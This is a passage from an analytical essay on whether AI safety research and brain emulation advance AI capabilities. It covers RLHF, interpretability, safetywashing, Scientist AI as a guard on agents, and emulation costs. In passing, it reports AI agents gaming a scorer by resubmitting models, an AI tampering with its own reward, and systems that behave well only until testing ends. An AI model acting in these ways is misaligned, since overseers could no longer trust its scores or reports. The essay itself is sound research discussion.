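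Gandhi knows what he values and what the pill does, but an AI trained by reinforcement learning may know neither. Suppose developers reward an AI for keeping patients healthy, and it later becomes able to edit its own code. If it has come to care about patients, it will leave the reward function alone or improve it, but if it has come to care about the reward itself, it may set the reward as high as possible and neglect the patients. The two versions could behave identically in training. Both were trained with the same reward function, so the difference must come from how the system learned and how it represents what it wants. To predict which version they will get, the developers need to know about the learning algorithm as well as the reward, and Byrnes's division was supposed to leave the learning algorithm to others.

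Byrnes thinks this sets too high a standard. People hand the world over to their children without proving that the children's values will stay the same, and he believes it is hard but possible to give an AI a similarly good disposition. Benson-Tilsen answers that he isn't asking for proof. In his view, someone who doesn't understand reflective stability doesn't yet understand what values are. Parents don't need this understanding because their children, being human, have human values more or less by default, but an AI designed from scratch does not.

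Benson-Tilsen seems right that the comparison with children assumes what alignment research is trying to achieve. But he hasn't shown that everything worth knowing about reflective stability would help to build AGI. The argument about Gandhi is a small but real insight into the subject, and it has been public for years without giving anyone a better learning algorithm. Harder results may help to build AGI. A related problem, the tiling agents problem, asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. In 2018 Soares said he had solved the original version, but he was in no hurry to write it up.

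### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build a capable AI that has no aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. Its two main parts would be a world model, which would generate theories to explain observations, and a separate program, which would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. It wouldn't act in the world or try to please anyone. Bengio wants to use it for research, including safety research, and as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

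If the design works, reflective stability matters much less, because the system has no aims that could change. Whether training can produce a very capable system with no aims is an open question. Even if it can, other people could still make the harmless question-answerer part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program could do this automatically.

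*Keep The Future Human*, an essay on how to limit advanced AI, classifies AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable, and argues that nobody should build one that is all three. It describes systems with two of these properties as more useful but riskier than those with fewer, and says they would need "major efforts to manage". Scientist AI would be general and highly capable but not autonomous, and autonomy is probably the easiest of the three properties for somebody else to add.

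So Scientist AI would make the intermediate stage less dangerous, but not safe. The system would be less likely to pursue a harmful aim, but its makers would still have to keep others from turning it into a system that would pursue one. The size of this risk depends on how well Scientist AI understands the world. If it understands the world no better than existing AI agents do, it adds little danger but may miss a clever agent's plan. If its understanding is much better, it would make a good guard, but also a very good component for a more powerful agent. This trade-off is less severe than the one Benson-Tilsen sees in emulation, because a guard has to recognise harmful plans but doesn't have to be able to think of every useful one.

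By Byrnes's test, some parts of the design also look safer to publish than others. Anyone building AGI would want a better world model, so publishing one would probably speed up capabilities. Methods for getting a system to report honest probabilities without pursuing a goal look much safer to publish, because a company that wants a powerful agent would not need them.

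## Has safety research in fact advanced AI capabilities?

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers have already sped up AI. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers made practical and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward that can be written as a formula, such as the score in a video game, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human judgement instead. People watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot, each clip a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices by assigning a reward to everything the robot did, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to maximize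 the predicted reward.

If the network gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If two options have rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is 73%. When people choose differently from the prediction, training adjusts the rewards to fit their choices better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

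The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was looking for a way to tell an AI what people want, and cited worries about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings already existed. The team lists ten papers on it from 2011 to 2016, and describes its own contribution as making it work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

OpenAI then applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict internet text. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the first model to give answers that the second model predicted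 would rank highly.

People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of this loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

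RLHF made the model slightly less capable by some academic tests, but users found it far more useful. Useful models bring in money, which pays for larger ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Christiano's defence and his critics

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his part in this. He had always expected simple RLHF to have serious problems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of a powerful AI's actions. He wanted to work on fixes such as debate, but these also rely on learning from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. Building RLHF showed that it was practical. He also argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating.

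He thought the harm was small, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and somebody would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. In a footnote he added afterwards, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

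A critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no capabilities-focused company had built its own version except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

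Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept an effect of that size, and thought it might bring AGI forward by a week or two. Allowing for everything else, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI and make the race worse.

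They also disagreed about how much of this to attribute to RLHF. The InstructGPT results count somewhat against Christiano, because people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a baseline trained only to imitate written examples. But OpenAI had a better alternative to RLHF than that baseline. It trained a later model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the model answers that people had rated highest, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the next version, which did use reinforcement learning, was only modestly better.

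The critic also cited Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, which insulted and threatened users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, companies may have needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell, but a guess about one chatbot can't settle the matter. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

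Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has value even if it would have happened later. This is fair, but any harm would also have come sooner. He also conceded that the benefit of being early was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected methods like debate to start working on fairly small models, and he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked on smaller models.

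RLHF therefore did advance commercially important capabilities, and safety researchers did much of the work. It is harder to say whether they brought the advance forward by months or by years. Christiano estimates a few days, but I am less confident in that figure than in the claim that they sped it up.

### Interpretability and the design of new models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers hope to use it to detect an AI's deception or hidden aims, but understanding networks better might also help people build better ones.

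*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives the example of Anthropic's 2022 research on "induction heads", parts of a language model that complete patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of "Dalloway". Anthropic found evidence that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

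In December 2022, researchers outside Anthropic proposed H3, a new design for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. H3 mostly replaces attention with a method whose computation grows much more slowly with length. To explain what any replacement for attention would have to do, H3's designers sketched how a small attention model could recall which item had followed another, and they credited the sketch to Anthropic's paper. The designers of Hyena, a successor to H3, also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration.

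The case study's author doubted that either design would shorten the time to AGI by much. One commenter was more skeptical, saying that other designers had also credited interpretability but that, as far as he knew, none of their ideas had remained in use in large models. His view now looks too dismissive, because Mamba, a later design that builds on H3, is used in commercial models from IBM and NVIDIA, usually alongside attention.

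Even so, interpretability probably deserves only a small share of the credit. H3 is named after HiPPO, which was earlier work on the same kind of model and owed nothing to induction heads. H3's designers were already trying to replace attention and would have noticed that their models were bad at recalling earlier words. Anthropic's paper explained more clearly what ability the models lacked, which may have saved the designers some time.

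Some commenters still thought interpretability did more for capabilities than for safety, because more people work on capabilities and easy improvements are more common there. One counted more papers that used interpretability findings to improve models than to align them. He could think of one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, adding a direction to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, and others suggested a few more. He recommended studying how models represent values, because those results would do less to improve capabilities. Another commenter thought the field was so far from affecting capabilities that secrecy would do more harm than publication. The record up to 2023 fits the latter view better, since people had found only weak examples of harm, but there were also few examples of interpretability making a model safer.

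### Companies founded in the name of safety

Christiano thought a better argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped to train language models in the first place. Dario Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2017 paper. Amodei then led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 before leaving in late 2020. In 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity.

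Both companies now build some of the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

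It is hard to establish how much computing power goes to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later. Gan also notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, which would make any such pledge hard to enforce.

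Publications give a rough indication. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort AI companies' research by title and found that the share about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic. It notes that the share may have fallen only because people working on products started publishing more. Sorting by title also doesn't measure how much money or computing power each project used.

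Language models could have been developed without these companies. Google researchers invented the transformer, the attention-based design behind them, and Christiano says the idea of first training such a model on large amounts of text had no connection to alignment. But OpenAI scaled the idea up sooner than its rivals and released the result to the public. Anthropic withheld its own chatbot in 2022 but has since become one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Amodei admits being ahead speeds up the field.

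I think founding these companies has probably done more to advance capabilities than any single result from alignment research. But this isn't expropriation in Benson-Tilsen's sense, because the safety-minded people built the models themselves, so nobody had to take their results. It is weak evidence that understanding how to align AI must also help people build it, and better evidence of the downside of the argument from access, by which safety researchers need the most capable models and so have a reason to develop them.

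### Do safety tests mostly measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the tests researchers use to measure safety. If models do better on a safety test whenever they become more capable, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. If B is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

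capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

A large model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, while a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every test below, a higher score means a safer model.

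| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 0.78 |
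| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just agree with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

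For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. The tests at the top of the table mostly measure knowledge, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. A model can identify flattery as wrong and still flatter people. GPQA is the clearest example of a test with two uses. It was meant to support research on supervising AI systems that are more knowledgeable than their supervisors, but it is now a standard measure of how good a model is at science.

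These results compare different models, so they mostly show that larger models do better on some safety tests, not that safety research causes capabilities to improve. A method can still raise a model's score on one of those tests without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a calibration measure that is useful for comparing ways of correcting one model's overconfidence but has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across different models. The study does show that a better score on TruthfulQA is poor evidence that a new model's developers have done anything for safety in particular.

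Later work suggests that such correlations are less stable than they look in a table. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on tests of AI agents. They measured capability with GPQA and a general knowledge test called MMLU. More capable models were better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models.

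One of Wang and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they scored the test, which asked models to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour were safe. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with overall accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised, although the latter correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models. They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had developed them. This would be expected if developers can make a model safer without making it more capable, though the study can't rule out other explanations.

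### Ten failures, fixed by AI

Testing a model before and after a safety change shows more directly whether safety work affects capabilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. They had AI agents do the research on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

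Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The score was the fraction of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result that the method closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% closed half the gap.

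The agents reduced all ten failures, and their methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues had also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison was unequal because the researchers could not test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

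To check for damage, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at any of them. This is good evidence that the remaining methods did little harm in those areas. It is weaker evidence about whether they advanced capabilities, because a method that made the model better at mathematics would also have passed. Still, researchers are unlikely to learn how to build AGI from training a small model for half an hour not to flatter people.

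The study depended on powerful AI because its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model far more capable than the ones they were fixing. But the fixes did not depend on a powerful model. Chen and colleagues banned the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour into the small ones, and about three-quarters of the methods used the small model's own answers as training material. Human researchers could have tested the same methods, but more slowly and at greater cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

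In one experiment, the model being trained was also powerful. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could do this only by creating training examples, and its best set contained about 2,400. The model trained on that set scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the two versions could differ more in other ways.

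I am more concerned that somebody could use the same procedure for other purposes, replacing the safety tests with tests of programming or mathematics and leaving the agents to raise those scores. This might even be easier, because it is simpler to check whether a program works than whether a model has stopped lying or learned to lie better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that automated research could contain errors that neither people nor the agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe.

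Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The study is therefore a good example of safety work with little apparent effect on capabilities. However, it covers failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Soares and Benson-Tilsen worry mainly about failures that researchers don't know how to measure.

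### What would have happened anyway?

Measuring how much any of this work advanced AI requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. In the case of RLHF, publication made the comparison harder. After OpenAI's safety researchers published the method in 2017, nobody could discover it independently, and companies that didn't need it yet could put off using it. That could explain the absence of independent RLHF teams in 2022, which the critic took as a sign that the method might have taken much longer to arrive without those researchers.

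Adding up the contributions doesn't work either. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that if two people found a company and neither would have done it alone, each can claim responsibility for everything the company does, and the total comes to twice its actual effect. Similarly, RLHF, the transformer, cheap computing power and OpenAI's decision to release a free chatbot may all have been necessary for ChatGPT's success, and blaming each for the entire race that followed would count that race four times.

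Even if people agreed on how many weeks were lost, they could still disagree about how much harm that did. Christiano argued that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did little harm, because so few people were working on reducing the risk in 2018. This is right if everything afterwards also happened a week earlier, since the time between the awakening and AGI would stay the same. But if the extra investment shortened that later period, the lost week would come from a time when many more people were working on safety and had much better models to study.

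Estimates for ChatGPT's release range from one week to sixteen, even though RLHF is the case with the best records. The effect of founding OpenAI or Anthropic is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what Google and a few hundred talented people would have done instead. RLHF is a clear counterexample to the claim that safety research never advances capabilities. But the record can't show that the field as a whole has done more harm than good, which Benson-Tilsen would need to use its history as a strong precedent against brain emulation.

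## Is a finished emulation safe enough, and soon enough, to justify the risk?

Whether emulation research is worth its risks depends on how much a finished emulation would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which is B in the break-even formula. B could be small if the emulation isn't trustworthy, if it arrives too late, or if nobody can afford to run enough copies to matter.

### What the 2011 workshop concluded

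Participants in the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop advised against speeding up emulation, even though they saw only a 14% chance of a good outcome from de novo AI. They thought that an earlier arrival of superintelligent machines would worsen the odds. In their workshop report, Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser call timing the "tiebreaker consideration", which suggests that the other arguments for and against emulation were about evenly balanced.

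Their report also argued that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before a whole emulation. In the 2012 discussion of the report, one reader objected that model neurons bring you no closer to a mind than transistors do. In what seems the better argument, another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons to produce intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that some of its subsystems are simpler than the whole.

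The 14% figure is a small group's opinion, and it is hard to tell what they counted as a good outcome. Wei Dai, who was much more pessimistic, wondered whether they had included partial successes. The figure also needs to be compared with the chance of a good outcome if the world tries for emulation first.

### Bostrom's three benefits and a second transition

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, examined that comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought that people who try to build an emulation may end up with neuromorphic AI, and that this would probably be bad. He then considered three reasons to think a finished emulation would be safer than AI, and had doubts about all of them.

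People understand human behaviour better than the behaviour of an artificial mind. But this knowledge covers ordinary humans, and nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. Bostrom added that engineers could make an AI understandable through careful design. That looked more promising in 2014 than it does now, since developers train language models without knowing in advance how they will work inside.

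An emulation would also inherit human values, but Bostrom worried that copying values might take a more accurate emulation than copying the ability to do a job. If so, a company could have an emulation it could sell before it had one with decent values. He also pointed out that humans often aren't very nice. One member of the reading group suggested looking to elephants, which don't hunt or make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

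The remaining benefit is that emulations might make the change to superintelligence more gradual. They might need so much computing power that nobody could run huge numbers of them at once, or they might be faster than biological people without being much cleverer. A slower change would give people more time to respond, but it would also make competition between several powers more likely, which Bostrom thought was bad. According to the summary, it is also unclear whether the change would be slower at all, because progress in emulation might be abrupt.

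Even if the emulations turn out well, somebody may still build a more powerful AI afterwards. Bostrom called this a second transition and expected it to be less explosive than if AI had come first, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous. The gap between the AI and its overseers would be smaller, which should make the AI easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also have a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. But the world would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one, and Bostrom found the overall effect unclear.

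Some arithmetic shows why. Let q be the chance that a push for emulation produces neuromorphic AI first, and n the chance of a good outcome if it does. Let e be the chance that the world gets safely through the arrival of emulations, and a the chance that it then gets safely through the arrival of AI. If one of the two always beats de novo AI, the chance of a good outcome is

q × n + (1 − q) × e × a.

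Suppose, for illustration, that n = 0.1, e = 0.7 and a = 0.4. Having emulations would then nearly triple the chance of surviving AI, from the workshop's 14% to 40%. The push gives a 19% chance of a good outcome if q = 0.5, but only 13.6% if q = 0.8, which is slightly worse than the workshop's 14%. So emulations could be very helpful once they exist and still not be worth pursuing, if the attempt usually ends in neuromorphic AI.

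Bostrom thought promoting emulation looked better to someone who

- doubts that humans can work out how to control AI by themselves,
- worries less about neuromorphic AI, the second transition and competition between several powers,
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and
- wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

The first two depend on judgements about which people still disagree. There is now more evidence about timing, and most of it is discouraging.

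### How faithful does the copy have to be?

Benson-Tilsen thinks the human brain has many features without which an emulation would lack humane values and be unsafe to run. He describes his examples as "somewhat fanciful" and says that real cases of people with unusual brains would make the point better. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low down behind the forehead, provides such cases. Some patients with this damage still score normally on intelligence tests but feel much less guilt and concern for other people. An emulation with a fault there might pass a medical exam but care too little about its patients to be a good doctor.

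Faults in the drives could do similar damage. If Byrnes is right that thousands of small groups of neurons supply them, a project could model the cortex accurately and still leave out the groups that make loneliness unpleasant or another person's pain upsetting. The emulation would remember having cared about its friends but might no longer care about them.

Some errors may be harmless. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's case suggested that random noise in every neuron's firing might cancel out, while subtly wrong memories could be much worse. Benson-Tilsen expects mostly the worse kind, with whole aspects of the brain's activity missing or distorted. The emulation might fail to form new concepts or to dread things it should, and the errors would compound as it kept thinking.

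A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition rated the safety case as weak and gives biological reasons for the same worry. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists its author only by the username djbinder. According to the memo, changing a single amino acid in one brain enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might enter states that no living brain can reach. Djbinder thinks a project could easily produce somebody who is "effectively drunk or insane".

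The copy also has to stay faithful long enough to be useful. One proposal is to start many copies of a person from the same snapshot, let each work for a fixed time, and have each pass its results to others. Benson-Tilsen was asked how long each copy would have to last for such an organisation to save the world within five years. He answered reluctantly, because he thought the question combined too many others. He was quite sceptical of copies that last two minutes or half an hour, but thought five to ten hours was barely plausible and a month was probably enough. He objected that a person who lasts 30 seconds couldn't tell good work from bad, so they would have to let serious mistakes through or reject nearly everything. A frozen emulation may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is well short of five hours.

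### What might a faithful copy become?

Even a perfect copy of a person could become dangerous. In the plan that Benson-Tilsen considers, the emulated person modifies themselves to become more intelligent, then finds some way to stop AGI from killing everyone. The modifications could accidentally damage their values. If their values survived, they might still become vastly more intelligent than anyone else and be corrupted by that power. They would also be cut off from ordinary human life and under immense pressure. Benson-Tilsen still thinks the plan could probably go well with safeguards, and that it would be worth the risk because the alternative is so dangerous.

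This is a weaker kind of safety than people originally hoped emulation would provide. Emulation was appealing because it could copy human values without anyone needing to understand them. But an emulated person who edits their own brain needs to know which changes will preserve their values. This is the problem of reflective stability, which Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment researchers can't avoid. Starting with good values would be a considerable advantage, but the emulated person would otherwise face much the same problem.

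The memo gives a more pessimistic view of such improvements. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making somebody much smarter is a far bigger change than giving them a drug. The effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose designers control its architecture.

The memo also expresses doubt that an unmodified emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, partly because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. The comparison with a person isn't quite fair, because an emulation is also software and its makers could record every signal in it. But they would still have to interpret a recording of 86 billion neurons, and they would lack the years of practice that researchers have had with language models.

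People might also want to study an emulation to learn about human values while aligning other AI. The memo argues that there is little need for this, because language models already contain a detailed picture of what people value and researchers can interview living people. That seems right if the goal is information about human values. But the original hope was for a mind that has those values, and a language model can describe them accurately without having them.

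A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's case raised a different problem, which is that one person's good values may not be good for everybody. Humans aren't perfectly aligned with each other, and societies with very unequal power have seldom treated their weaker members well. A few greatly enhanced emulations would be more powerful, relative to everyone else, than any past ruling class. Choosing carefully whom to emulate would help, but nobody has held such power before, so no one's record shows how they would use it.

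Some of the obvious safeguards might mistreat the emulated person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that morally acceptable AI development should avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration. A faithful copy of a person is about as strong a candidate for moral consideration as any software could be. Restarting the copy a thousand times to see how it responds to temptation might be good safety practice, but would be hard to defend if the copy could suffer. The original person must also agree to die, at least temporarily, because current scanning methods destroy the brain.

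### Can ordinary people check a copied mouse?

One of Benson-Tilsen's commenters thinks emulation has a large advantage over alignment research because people can tell whether they are making progress. It doesn't take a genius to test whether a copied mouse behaves like a mouse. People trying to align a superintelligence have no comparable test, and those trying to make humans smarter may wait years to learn whether it worked.

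A laboratory could teach a mouse the way through a maze, scan its brain, and put the emulation at the entrance of a simulated copy of the maze. If the emulation went straight to the food, and emulations of untrained mice didn't, the team would have good evidence that it had copied a memory. The team could also test the update rules by teaching the emulation a second maze and checking a simulated week later whether it remembered both. Alignment researchers would welcome an experiment with results this easy to interpret.

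The simulated flies of 2026 show how easily people can misjudge tests of emulated animals, so tests of emulated mice would need controls, such as repeating the test with scrambled wiring.

A mouse is also a poor test of the properties that matter most in a person. It has no views on how to treat strangers, and it can't be tempted by the chance to rule the world. Values show mostly in long-term behaviour, which is particularly hard to validate, according to the memo. A human emulation would also know it was being tested and could behave well until the tests ended, a problem that testers of advanced AI face too. So the advantage is real for a mouse but shrinks as the project gets nearer to a person, although friends of the original could still notice faults that nobody would notice in a new kind of AI.

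The commenter's point also does little to answer the objection about partial emulations. Tests that show whether a mouse's cortex is learning properly would help anyone else trying to get a copied cortex to learn.

### Tens of billions of dollars and the late 2040s

Schons gives what he calls an optimistic budget and timetable for a first human emulation. He thinks researchers could emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human emulation between the late 2040s and the end of the century.

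His estimates depend on mapping getting much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million, mainly because a new Google program cuts proofreading about eightyfold and because laboratories can swell brain tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. But he thinks the first map of a human brain would cost around $100 billion at current equipment prices. His figure of tens of billions for a complete emulation therefore only makes sense if equipment becomes much cheaper first.

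The memo's calculation for the human scan shows where the money would go. The best published method for swollen tissue images 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, so one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it would take

1,200,000 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 900,000 microscope-years.

Some existing microscopes work 56 times as fast, but not yet at the resolution needed to trace every connection. If engineers combined that speed with the needed resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. A project about the size of a large factory, with 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers, could then finish in one year for roughly $4 billion. Using electron microscopes would cost closer to $100 billion.

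Even if a human emulation met Schons's timetable, it might not be the kind that people worried about AI are hoping for, since he expects it to be generic. The memo also describes his emulation as frozen. That may be unfair, because Schons lists changes in the brain's wiring among the requirements for any viable emulation. But the minimum standard in the report he co-wrote leaves them out. Neither his essay nor the memo reliably estimates the cost of getting the update rules right.

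The memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. AGI would then probably arrive by about 2036, more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, which would fail Bostrom's condition that the two arrive at about the same time. Foresight Institute (2023), a non-profit that held a workshop on whether to speed up emulation for safety, named a similar condition, that AGI should not be extremely close. Its other conditions were that a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly and would not bring other risks.

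A concerted effort seems unlikely to close a gap of more than ten years. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. An extra billion dollars would pay for decades of work at that rate, but a field this small can't hire and train people fast enough to spend it well. The memo predicts basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, might change the timetable, but there is little sign of anyone offering it.

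Advanced AI would also speed up the work, but Schons points out that much of it consists of handling biological tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. The memo estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and cost were no constraint. Working out the update rules would take three to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Copying and testing at least one mouse would take another two to four months, and scanning and reconstructing the human brain two to four more. These steps have to happen mostly in order. By the memo's estimate, six months is possible if nearly everything works the first time, but more than a year is more realistic.

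A year is a short wait for a new technology, but an unaligned AGI could do a lot of harm in that time. If the AGI is trustworthy enough to build the emulation, people need the emulation less. If it isn't, they would be relying on an AGI they can't trust to build the mind that is supposed to keep it in check.

### The cost of running one

A human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in newer chips, according to the memo. Most of the detailed calculations are in appendices that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, and the author calls them rough.

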